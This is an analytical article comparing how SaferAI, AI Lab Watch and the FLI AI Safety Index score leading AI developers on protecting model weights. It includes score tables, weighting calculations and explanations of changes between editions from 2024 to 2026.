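Amazon has the highest score for containment measures, 74%, which comes from 90% for definition and 50% for proof. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" without explaining what they were, and received 0%.

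SaferAI gave Amazon 50% for proof, crediting its use of formal methods, which are mathematical checks that software does what its designers intended. SaferAI suggests that Amazon could use them to prove in advance that its security measures are sufficient. This would work for some measures, such as encryption, but formal methods could never supply the whole proof, because correct software won't stop an attacker who bribes an employee with legitimate access.

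### Companies that set goals and companies that list measures

A company's scores for goals and measures can differ widely. Google DeepMind has the highest score for containment goals, 63%, because it ties capability thresholds to RAND's security levels and gives reasons for each pairing, but it scores only 25% for measures. Amazon scores 25% for goals and 74% for measures. OpenAI scores 40% for measures but only 5% for goals, because it declines to state how much containment would be enough.

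Readers of DeepMind's framework know which attackers the company aims to stop but not how. Amazon's framework says much more about its defences, but readers can't easily tell which attackers Amazon thinks they can stop. Amazon's approach earns more points because SaferAI gives measures more than twice the weight of goals. This weighting favours companies with a lot of security documentation. Amazon, for example, already runs a large cloud business and could describe services it had built for its customers.

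Some of the scores for goals are open to dispute. DeepMind received 50% for stating its goals in numbers because it cites RAND's levels. Anthropic, at 10%, was the only other company to score above zero. But the number in "SL3" is a label for a class of attackers, not a probability of theft or anything else a company could measure. A stricter reviewer might have given DeepMind zero, which would have cut its overall score for goals from 63% to 38%.

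Meta received 75% for goals stated in words. As an example of such a goal, Stelling and colleagues quote Meta's rule for the most dangerous models, "Access is strictly limited to a small number of experts". Under SaferAI's definitions, this looks more like a measure than a goal, yet Meta received only 10% for measures. A company's score can change depending on where reviewers count such a sentence.

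G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, received the highest score for goals stated in words, 90%. One of its security goals is to make it "highly unlikely" that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could obtain a model's weights. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The text is specific, but a framework that SaferAI helped to write is likely to fit SaferAI's criteria well.

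Stelling and colleagues find that companies across the industry define containment measures more precisely than deployment safeguards. They compare the best scores, 74% for containment and 40% for deployment, and suggest that the gap exists because companies can borrow established containment methods from cybersecurity. This explanation is plausible, but the difference comes mostly from Amazon and, to a lesser extent, Microsoft, which scores 49% for containment. The median company scores about 28% for containment and 25% for deployment, so the typical framework is hardly more precise about theft than about misuse.

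### Mentioning security and committing to it

METR compares the same twelve companies' frameworks but mainly records whether each one contains a given element. METR says its early comparison covered three policies, and that the developer promised in each to protect model weights against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries".

SaferAI's scores show how quickly the numbers fall when a reader looks for more than a mention:

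| What the company's framework contains | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| At least a bare mention of a containment goal (10% or more) | 12 |
| A structured description of containment measures (50% or more) | 6 |
| Containment measures in substantial detail (75% or more) | 2 |
| Partial proof that the measures suffice (50% or more) | 1 |
| A structured process for third-party verification (50% or more) | 0 |

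The same contrast appears in promises to stop work when protection is inadequate. METR finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but at least eight companies score 25% or less on SaferAI's criterion about pausing. Many companies therefore say they might stop, but few have firmly committed to stopping under conditions an outsider could recognise.

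A yes-or-no count can show whether frameworks now commonly cover a topic, but it would treat xAI's single sentence about "appropriate" security the same as Amazon's three pages. SaferAI's scale is more informative for someone who wants to hold a company to its commitments.

### How the method changed after 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings, on the 0-to-5 scale, in October 2024. They also drew on research papers and the documents released with new models. Chow (2024) reported in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk.

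SaferAI switched to percentages and began rating frameworks alone in July 2025, when its ratings already covered twelve companies and the current four parts, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter. Stelling and colleagues published the full method and reasoning in a paper in December 2025 and revised the paper in March 2026.

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out other documents. A framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did only once. Some companies publish far more than others, so counting other documents could favour the larger ones. The documents that accompany new models also vary too much in detail, even within one company, to compare consistently.

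Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook DeepMind. These changes are not evidence that Anthropic's or DeepMind's security or commitments got worse, because the two ratings measured different things. The 2024 rating was a mark out of 5 for everything a company had published, while the 2025 rating was a percentage for one document. That switch could lower DeepMind's score more than that of a company that publishes little, because DeepMind publishes a great deal of research.

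The scores from July 2025 and those in the paper are easier to compare, because the scale and the range of documents stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces the July scores of five companies. For containment goals, they compare with the paper as follows:

| Company | July 2025 | Paper | Did the company change its framework in between? |
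|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 43% | 30% | No |
| OpenAI | 5% | 5% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 63% | Yes, in September 2025 |
| Meta | 38% | 38% | No |
| xAI | 5% | 13% | Yes, in August 2025 |

Anthropic's drop almost certainly reflects a change in scoring, since Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis. SaferAI looked for containment goals for "most" capability thresholds in the July version but for "all" of them in the paper. Anthropic, which had set no goal for ASL-4, would lose points under the stricter wording. The reviewers may also have read the same text more critically the second time. The drop fits poorly with the paper's statement that SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that readers can track progress.

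xAI's small rise probably comes from its new framework, since the criteria had become stricter, not more lenient. The new text was weaker in other ways. In February 2025 xAI had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, and in August it dropped that promise. This lowered its scores for outside checks on deployment safeguards, while its score for containment goals went up.

Stelling and colleagues left DeepMind's score for containment goals unchanged under its new framework, but lowered its score for monitoring whether protections still work, a criterion that covers containment along with other safeguards. In the old version, DeepMind wrote that it "will" update its case for a model's safety through simulated attacks and new analysis of threats. In the new version, it wrote only that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary.

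Under its February 2026 policy, which the paper doesn't score, Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally if its protections fall short. It published a long explanation for the change. If the new policy scored lower on pausing, that would reflect a real change in what the company promises, unlike the earlier drop in Anthropic's score for containment goals.

### Google DeepMind's objection

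SaferAI published its July 2025 ratings in the same week as an edition of the AI Safety Index came out, and *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* covered both. Google DeepMind replied publicly that such reports miss much of its safety work.

SaferAI deliberately excludes DeepMind's research and the documents it publishes with its models. DeepMind scored 20% overall, one point behind Meta, partly because DeepMind's framework relies more on optional wording. The gap probably doesn't mean that Meta does more work on safety.

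The objection is weaker for containment. DeepMind scored low on measures because its framework names the security levels it aims for but describes few of the steps for reaching them. Research on other safety problems, however good, wouldn't show who can access the weights or how DeepMind would notice a theft. In 2024, SaferAI could have counted any steps DeepMind described in other documents, but it no longer does. The company could raise its score by describing the steps in its framework, or by committing to an outside audit if it prefers to keep them secret.

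## What did AI Lab Watch count as good security?

AI Lab Watch's 2024 scorecard had a general category called "Security". For the 2025 rebuild, Zach Stein-Perlman replaced it with "Prep for extreme security", which gave companies credit for preparing to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The rebuilt scorecard gave almost no credit for well-described defences against ordinary criminals, which earn points from SaferAI.

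### The 2024 scorecard

For the first version, Stein-Perlman collected actions that companies could take to make AI safer, then scored companies on whether they were taking them. He had wanted the scorecard to attract public attention, but a few weeks before the launch he realised it was not on track to. He published it largely to get feedback on whether to continue and what the project should be for.

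Stein-Perlman told a reader that a version of AI Lab Watch designed to attract attention would need criteria that more people could agree with and that focused less on existential risk. It would also need a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected somebody else to produce one soon. The AI Safety Index, which came out later that year, has the organisation and the experts. AI Lab Watch had neither, but unlike readers of the Index, its readers knew whose judgement each score was.

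Stein-Perlman also sent questions directly to several companies and published the list a week later in *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Security had its own heading. Another question was whether companies do anything to avoid helping others build powerful models by imitating theirs, which would include distillation. Before publication he received one reply, from someone who wrote in a personal capacity and answered none of the questions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later sent corrections, and Stein-Perlman raised the company's overall score from 45 to 48. The increase apparently came from better information rather than any new action by Anthropic, so a company could gain points just by talking to the rater.

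The launch post and the comments on it don't give the criteria in the Security category or their weights. It's unclear from them whether companies earned points for security certificates, outside audits, penetration tests (simulated break-ins by hired experts), particular practices, a clean record on breaches or promises of stronger protection. The 2025 scorecard doesn't show what the earlier criteria were, because Stein-Perlman rewrote the content from scratch.

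Stein-Perlman's doubts about the category are better documented. A reader remarked that Google seemed to have better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman agreed, but replied that the quality of a company's security is hard to capture with "objective criteria based on public information". He had put disclaimers about this in several places, including the homepage, and asked for criteria that would reflect Google's strengths. The reader suggested checking whether staff log in with physical security keys, small devices that are much harder to steal remotely than a password. The reader said Google used them, while other places didn't do so reliably.

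The suggestion shows why such a checklist is hard to write. An outsider can learn that a company uses security keys only if the company or its staff mention it. Security keys are also a form of multifactor authentication, which RAND already expects at SL1. The practices that separate SL3 from SL4, such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave, are even harder to see from outside. A scorecard based on what companies disclose would therefore tend to reward basic practices.

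### A standard set by the strongest attackers

The 2025 version of AI Lab Watch defined good security in one sentence, which said a company should be preparing to protect its weights and code from the most determined attacks by "the top cyber-capable institutions", the attackers that define SL5. The company should have that protection in place once AI "massively boosts R&D".

The deadline in this sentence is a level of capability, not a date. A company far from SL5 today could still score well if it had a credible plan to get there before its models greatly sped up research. Without a plan for defending against states, a company could score close to zero even if it were able to stop every criminal gang. The best score in July 2025 was 5%.

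In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman explained why he cared so much about this point. Suppose a developer builds an AI that greatly accelerates AI research, and a rival steals it immediately. The rival can now move just as fast, so the developer can't slow down to work on safety without risking being overtaken. If no one steals the weights, the developer has some time to spare. He thought preventing the theft required SL5. He added that theft would leave the world in a worse geopolitical position than a solid American lead would, and that some security measures would also help against tampering with training data or against models that misbehave inside the company.

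The argument depends on what a developer would do with a secure lead. A company could spend the extra time on safety, but it could also use that time to get further ahead. Stein-Perlman words his claim cautiously, saying it is "much easier to tell a story" in which developers prioritise safety if nobody can steal such models immediately. Someone who doubts that story might still want strong security to keep dangerous models away from hostile states.

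Preparation matters because nobody can build this level of protection quickly. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a massive investment, probably with government help. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of around 40 people from across the industry that wanted to give American developers the option of using SL5 within three years. On either timeline, a company that started preparing only when its models were transforming research would be too late.

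### What the companies were planning

The plans Stein-Perlman found in companies' frameworks in August 2025 fell well short of this standard. Google DeepMind's plan went no higher than SL4, and neither does its 2026 framework. OpenAI intended to write a stricter security standard at some point. xAI's framework had nothing on future security.

Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states. It tied that promise to models that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, but Stein-Perlman didn't think the company was on track to keep the promise by the time it expected such models.

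He also expected companies to abandon their plans if they became too costly, and pointed out that three of the four frameworks allowed for this:

- OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than that developer and judge that it wasn't meaningfully adding to the overall risk.
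- Google DeepMind described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.
- Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Stein-Perlman partly accepted the reasoning behind these clauses. SL5 is expensive, and he thought that even a company focused on safety shouldn't adopt it alone while less careful competitors rushed ahead. He could still fairly mark companies down under his criterion because it covers preparation, and a company can develop the ability to operate at SL5 without switching to it before its competitors do.

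Ideally, he wrote, companies would "sprint for SL5". If that was too burdensome, a company could keep its security substantially better than its competitors' and prepare to prove it. It could also say publicly that competition was making security worse, and seek an agreement for all of them to improve together. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had made the public statement. Evidence on the rest would mostly have to come from the company, so a low score on preparation may also reflect how little companies had disclosed.

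### What does a percentage mean?

Stein-Perlman warned readers not to take the rebuilt scorecard's figures too seriously. He wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and described the scores and weights as largely judgement calls. In the post announcing the new version, he said he saw it mostly as a collection of information.

One reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would convey less. Someone who helped design the site added that the table shows people where to look, usually where companies' scores vary most or are unusually high or low. Another reader called it "silly to give a score based on guesswork" and challenged those who disagreed to explain what 100%, 50% or 37% meant.

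The designer's defence works well for the security row, where a reader can quickly see from the near-zero scores that Stein-Perlman thought no company was seriously preparing for the strongest attackers. But it doesn't answer the question about percentages. SaferAI publishes a description of each of its seven possible scores, so a company that receives 50% can argue that its framework meets the description for 75%. In AI Lab Watch's security category, 100% would presumably mean that a company was fully on course to withstand top-priority state attacks in time, but the category's definition doesn't describe a score of 50%. A gap of two or three points between companies could come from a single sentence in a policy.

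The category weights are also hard to interpret. Stein-Perlman based each category's weight on its current importance for safety and on how much useful information its criteria captured. A low weight could therefore mean that a category mattered little or that outsiders could hardly assess it. The difficulty of assessing security may explain why he gave it the same weight as preventing misuse through a company's own service, although he considered theft of model weights a much larger problem.

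### Which attackers could each company stop?

Stein-Perlman's written judgements from August 2025 are more informative about the companies' security at the time. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might be able to help extremists make biological weapons. A few months earlier, companies had argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. Now the case for safety depended on protective measures to stop extremists from misusing the models through the companies' services or obtaining the weights.

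He considered SL3 appropriate for the models of that time, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, though he thought assuring safety would take SL5. His main concern was that criminals would steal a model's weights and then publish them or let them spread in some other way. He noted that a more sophisticated attacker could also steal the weights and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly, and that the companies avoided discussing this possibility. SL3 was his compromise between this risk and the disadvantage to a company of acting alone.

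He then compared what each company said about its security with what he believed:

| Company | What the company said | Stein-Perlman's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercriminals and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the exception for many insiders is dubious |
| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risks; named no attackers | Probably slightly above SL2 |
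| Google DeepMind | Had implemented SL2, as its framework recommended | "Totally credible", but seemingly inadequate for its current models |
| xAI | Secure enough to stop a motivated attacker who isn't backed by a state | Very implausible, and xAI offered no justification |

The exception in Anthropic's standard covers insiders who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. Stein-Perlman argued that this probably includes many people, and that many outside attackers could gain the same access by hacking an employee's account or computer. Anthropic added the exception shortly before it had to meet the standard, and he presumed that the company couldn't have met the old version. RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against insiders, so Anthropic's claim, even if entirely true, would fall short of SL3 on that point.

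A related dispute concerns the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the computers of the companies hosting them. It interprets Anthropic's policy as a promise to withstand corporate spies at those companies, which it says Anthropic probably couldn't do. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded in a note on the post. The disagreement shows that a security assessment can depend heavily on who counts as an insider, which a percentage score can't convey.

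Stein-Perlman was harsher about xAI than about Anthropic, although both companies claimed they could withstand skilled criminals. He noted that few technology companies are that secure and that even Google didn't claim to be. xAI hadn't demonstrated anything about its security, and he saw little reason to think it was ahead of its competitors.

He based all of these judgements on public statements and his general knowledge of the industry, with no inside evidence on how any of the four companies stored its weights. His wording shows how sure he was, from a guess about OpenAI to near certainty that DeepMind had reached SL2. It also separates whether a company's claim is believable from whether the security it claims is good enough, a distinction that a score can easily blur. DeepMind's claim was the most believable of the four, partly because it was so modest.

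DeepMind and Anthropic had the top two scores for preparing for extreme security, with 5% and 3%. But in August, Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic's claimed protection would be adequate for its current models and that DeepMind's probably wasn't. The two results are compatible because the scorecard was about future defence against states, while the August post was mainly about criminals and extremists trying to steal existing models. OpenAI and xAI both scored 0% for preparation, although he had a rough idea of OpenAI's current level of security and didn't believe what xAI said about its own.

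Stein-Perlman stopped updating AI Lab Watch the following month, so its scores do not reflect the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 or DeepMind's framework from April 2026.

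## How did the developers rank on security, and how much did it count?

Anthropic has the highest overall result on all three scorecards, but two of them rank another company first on security. Amazon has the best score for containment measures in SaferAI's ratings, and Google DeepMind has the best security score in AI Lab Watch. The AI Safety Index has no security score, but Anthropic ranks first on the nearest substitute, the grade for a company's safety framework.

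Security is a small part of each overall score, so a company can lead overall without leading on security. It makes up 12% of the score in AI Lab Watch and about 6% in SaferAI's ratings. In the AI Safety Index, it would make up about 2% at most if reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally.

### SaferAI's containment scores

SaferAI gives each company two containment scores, one for the measures it describes and one for the goals it sets. The table lists the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues rated, in order of their scores for measures.

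| Company | Containment measures | Containment goals | Overall score | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 18% | 6th (tied) |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 18% | 6th (tied) |
| Anthropic | 40% | 30% | 34% | 1st |
| OpenAI | 40% | 5% | 33% | 2nd |
| G42 | 34% | 45% | 24% | 3rd |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 13% | 16% | 8th (tied) |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 63% | 20% | 5th |
| Cohere | 19% | 13% | 8% | 12th |
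| Meta | 10% | 38% | 21% | 4th |
| Magic | 6% | 25% | 11% | 10th |
| Naver | 0% | 5% | 10% | 11th |
| xAI | 0% | 13% | 16% | 8th (tied) |

Developers' ranking on containment measures only loosely matches their overall ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.57 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 are near the top of both lists. Amazon and Microsoft lead on containment measures but are in the middle overall, while Meta is ninth on containment measures and fourth overall.

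Amazon ranks low overall because its framework covers little besides security. It scores 11% for risk identification, 16% for risk analysis and evaluation, and 22% for governance. It scores only 23% even for risk treatment, which includes containment measures, because it scores 8% for continuous monitoring.

Meta finishes a point ahead of Google DeepMind overall, although DeepMind beats it on both containment scores. Under SaferAI's weights, DeepMind's security levels give it a lead on containment that adds about 1.1 points to the overall score. Meta's lead on risk modelling (working out step by step how a model could cause harm) adds 2.8 points, because its framework describes concrete threat scenarios.

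#### Changes between editions

SaferAI has published overall scores for the leading developers since October 2024. Chow covered the first ratings in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, and TIME compared them with the second edition in July 2025.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Paper (revised March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 (44%) | 35% | 34% |
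| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% ("very weak") | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

Mistral was also rated "very weak" in 2024, but the paper does not score it because it has no framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the paper's scores are not the most recent.

xAI's rise from 0% to 18% came mainly from new documents. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow in 2024 that xAI had received the lowest possible score because it had published almost nothing about risk management. He hoped it would publish something within six months, and it released a draft framework in February 2025. Meta published its framework the same month. Neither company gained much from security: in the paper, xAI still has 0% for containment measures and Meta has 10%.

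TIME reported that Anthropic's score fell from 44% to 35% partly because the company had removed commitments to tackle insider threats at the capability level of its Claude 4 models. Anthropic made the change days before it released those models in May 2025, and Campos called it "very bad process". SaferAI also said that its more detailed method accounted for some of the differences between editions.

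Judging by the weights, the new method probably lowered the score more than Anthropic's weaker containment commitments did. Containment goals and measures are together worth about 6 points under the 2025 method, and Anthropic still earns more than 2 of them in the paper. Weaker commitments could therefore explain at most about 4 of the 9 lost points, even if Anthropic had previously deserved full marks. The true figure is probably much smaller, unless the dropped commitments also lowered its score on other criteria.

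The later changes are small, and some come from SaferAI reading the same text differently. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced part of the July 2025 ratings in a grading sheet, *Indicator Risk Identification*. OpenAI scored 10% in those ratings for justifying which risks its framework leaves out. In the paper it scores 50% on the same criterion, although its framework hadn't changed. Meta's overall score for risk identification fell from 33% to 23%, also without a new framework.

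xAI did have a new framework, and its overall score fell by two points. Its score for risk identification rose from 5% to 22%, probably because the new text sets out in five steps how someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. That gain was worth about 4 points of the total, so xAI must have lost about 6 points on the other three parts. Its weaker promises on outside testing account for some of that loss.

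### AI Lab Watch's security scores

AI Lab Watch gave two of seven companies any credit for preparing to protect their weights and code from the strongest attackers. These are its scores as of July 13, 2025:

| Company | "Prep for extreme security" | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 3% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 17% |
| Meta | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 3% |
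| DeepSeek | 0% | 1% |

DeepMind's lead over Anthropic on security is worth only 0.24 points of the overall score. Anthropic more than makes up for it elsewhere, especially in risk assessment, where it scores 44% to DeepMind's 29%.

The security scores did not change in the two months before Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. Over that period, Anthropic's score for preventing misuse rose from 12% to 14%, OpenAI's from 5% to 9% and xAI's from 0% to 1%. The companies' new claims about security that summer would have added little to their scores, because they did not cover attacks by the most capable states.

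Anthropic's overall score fell from 48% in 2024 to 27% in 2025, but Stein-Perlman rewrote the criteria for 2025, so the drop doesn't show that the company got worse.

### Safety Frameworks grades in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index's grade for Safety Frameworks is only a rough proxy for a security grade, because the security of model weights is only part of one of the domain's four indicators. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition of the index also had a "Cisco Security Risk Evaluation" indicator under Current Harms, but it tested how easily automated jailbreaks could defeat a model's safeguards, not how well the developer protected its information.

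Each cell in the table gives the Safety Frameworks grade, then the overall grade and score in brackets. The December 2024 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (C, 2.13) | C (C+, 2.64) | C+ (C+, 2.67) | B- (C+, 2.66) |
| OpenAI | D- (D+, 1.32) | C (C, 2.10) | C+ (C+, 2.31) | C+ (C, 2.28) |
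| Google DeepMind | D- (D+, 1.55) | D+ (C-, 1.76) | C+ (C, 2.08) | C (C, 2.01) |
| Meta | F (F, 0.65) | D+ (D, 1.06) | D+ (D, 1.10) | C- (D+, 1.32) |
| xAI | F (D-, 0.75) | D+ (D, 1.23) | D+ (D, 1.17) | D (F, 0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (D, 1.11) | F (F, 0.62) | D- (D, 1.12) | D- (D-, 0.88) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (F, 0.37) | F (D, 1.02) | F (F, 0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | F (D-, 0.98) | D- (D-, 0.87) |
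| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (F, 0.33) |

#### December 2024 to July 2025

All five companies that had a framework by mid-2025 received better grades than in December 2024. OpenAI improved most, from D- to C. New and revised documents explain part of the improvement. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks or drafts in February 2025, OpenAI revised its framework in April, and Anthropic revised its policy in May.

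The Future of Life Institute also changed its method, cutting the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and having SaferAI analyse the frameworks for the panel. Two of the seven reviewers left and a new one joined. For Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which already had frameworks, readers can't tell from the grades alone whether a change came from better policies or from different evidence and graders.

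Anthropic's grade rose from D+ to C even though it had weakened its promises on insider threats about a month before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 24, 2025. That change helped to lower Anthropic's score in SaferAI's ratings. Improvements elsewhere or the new method outweighed any penalty the panel gave for the change.

#### July to December 2025

DeepMind made the largest gain in the next edition, from D+ to C+, after publishing a new framework in September 2025. In SaferAI's assessment of the same framework, however, Stelling and colleagues found that DeepMind had made several commitments vaguer, and they gave it 20% overall, the same as in July. They raised its score for covering known risks from 25% to 75%, which may also explain the panel's higher grade. DeepMind's score for containment goals didn't change, so the new framework's treatment of security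 probably doesn't explain the better grade.

The Future of Life Institute listed as progress that Meta and xAI had published finished frameworks, but both companies stayed at D+. It also recommended that Anthropic provide clearer evidence that its "deployment and security safeguards" could meaningfully reduce the risks they were meant for.

#### December 2025 to July 2026

Anthropic's grade then rose from C+ to B-, but the Future of Life Institute did not cite new evidence about security among its reasons. Reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, citing its "definitions, thresholds, risk tiers, and threat modeling". They also credited the company with a named officer responsible for the policy, outside checks on whether it follows its procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports.

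One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade still improved, because the domain grade combines such criticism with credit for detail and governance. This could also hide a change in security, since a company could drop a promise about protecting its weights and still earn a better grade by appointing an auditor.

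DeepMind's grade fell from C+ to C, even though reviewers praised its security levels in the same edition. They objected that it lacked an audit and a clear decision-maker, and that it had effectively given up its earlier commitments to pause. Meta rose from D+ to C- after it described risks and threats in more detail. xAI fell from D+ to D, and reviewers criticized it for having no defined decision-maker and no audit or oversight body. Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D- without publishing a framework, partly because it had a dedicated safety team.

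The panel changed again for this edition, with two reviewers leaving and one joining. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, so nobody outside the Institute can tell how much of a one-step change in a developer's grade comes from the new panel.

#### Changes in the overall grades

Better grades for safety frameworks account for part of the leaders' progress since 2024. Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.53 between December 2024 and July 2026. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from D+ to B-, a gain of 1.0 to 1.7 points in that domain. This added 0.17 to 0.28 points to the overall score, about a third to a half of the total rise.

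Since December 2025, changes in other domains have affected overall scores more. Anthropic's overall score was almost unchanged in July 2026 despite its better framework grade, because its grades for risk assessment and information sharing fell. xAI lost about half a point overall. For the first time since the Index began, it didn't answer the survey, and its grades fell from D to F for governance and from C to D for information sharing. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C on a difference of 0.03 points, though its framework grade didn't change.

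### Where the scorecards agree and where they disagree

All three scorecards rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The order of these five depends on which figure stands for security:

| Figure | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| SaferAI, containment measures | Anthropic and OpenAI (tied), Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| SaferAI, containment goals | Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI |
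| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, then OpenAI, Meta and xAI (tied at 0%) |
| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |

xAI's rank is the most consistent across the scorecards. It is last or tied for last on every figure except SaferAI's containment goals, where it is fourth. Anthropic never ranks below third.

Whether DeepMind or Anthropic ranks higher depends on what the rater looks for. DeepMind comes first on the two figures that depend on which attackers a company plans to withstand, while Anthropic is ahead on the two based on how detailed the measures are or how good the framework is as a whole.

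OpenAI's position varies even more. It tied for first on containment measures, came last on containment goals and got 0% from AI Lab Watch. All three can be accurate, because a company can describe its current defences well without explaining what they should withstand or how it will prepare for state attackers.

Microsoft, which is outside this group of five, shows a similar split. It has the second-best score among the twelve developers for containment measures in SaferAI's ratings, but 0% for security in AI Lab Watch.

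For these five companies, the Index's order matches SaferAI's order for containment measures, apart from the tie. This is weak evidence that the Index measures security, because the Institute borrows from SaferAI and the two scorecards are therefore not independent. The Index's overall scores also produce exactly the same order, so reviewers could have arrived at it without considering theft.

The overall rankings differ too. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index both rate DeepMind well above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues regard the assessments as complementary because they measure different things, which is reasonable for the overall scores. But the security rankings answer different questions, so a reader has to decide which question matters to them before choosing a ranking.

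### How much security counts in each total

Security can carry a large weight in a company's total score and still do little to separate companies, if they all score close to zero on it.

| Scorecard | Security's share of the total | Points it contributed, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 6.1% | 0.1 (Naver) to 3.7 (Amazon), out of 100 |
| AI Lab Watch | 12% | 0 (five companies) to 0.6 (Google DeepMind), out of 100 |
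| AI Safety Index | 2.1% at equal weights, shared with other safeguards | Unknown, because reviewers grade only whole domains |

SaferAI gives security half as much weight as AI Lab Watch does, but security separates the companies by about six times as many points in SaferAI's ratings.

#### AI Lab Watch

The calculation is simplest for AI Lab Watch, which gives one score and one weight for each category. Security has a weight of 12%, so Anthropic's 3% adds:

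**0.12 × 3 = 0.36 points**

This is a little over 1% of Anthropic's total of 27. Risk assessment contributes 11.9 points and boosting safety research contributes 9.5. DeepMind's 5% for security adds 0.6 points to its total of 21. The overall order would have stayed the same if Stein-Perlman had given every company zero for security.

Full marks for security would have added 12 points to OpenAI's total, lifting it from about 17 to 29 and into first place, ahead of Anthropic's 27. If nothing else changed, OpenAI would have needed about 30% for security to overtake DeepMind and about 84% to overtake Anthropic. The other companies with 0% could not have reached first place even with full marks. Meta would have had about 17 points, still just behind OpenAI.

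Security therefore had real weight in AI Lab Watch's formula but almost no influence on its published ranking.

#### SaferAI

SaferAI's weights form a tree, so a criterion's share of the overall score is the product of the weights above it. Containment measures make up 35% of the section on mitigation measures. That section is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total:

**0.25 × 0.50 × 0.35 = 4.4%**

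Containment goals are 35% of the section on control indicators. That section is 30% of a larger group, which in turn makes up 65% of risk analysis and evaluation:

**0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35 = 1.7%**

Together they account for 6.1%. The contributions of the five leading developers and the two companies with the best scores for measures are:

| Company | Points from measures | Points from goals | Both | Overall score |
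|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 18 |
| Microsoft | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 33 |
| Meta | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 21 |
| xAI | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Containment accounts for about a fifth of Amazon's overall score and about a fifteenth of Anthropic's.

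Six points can change the order of companies with similar totals. With full marks for both containment scores, OpenAI would rise to about 37% and pass Anthropic, and xAI would rise from 16% to about 22%, moving from joint eighth to fourth. With no credit for containment, Anthropic would fall to about 32% and second place, and Amazon would fall from joint sixth to ninth.

No company below second place could reach the top two by improving its containment scores alone. G42 is nine points behind OpenAI, and full marks for containment would add less than four points to its score.

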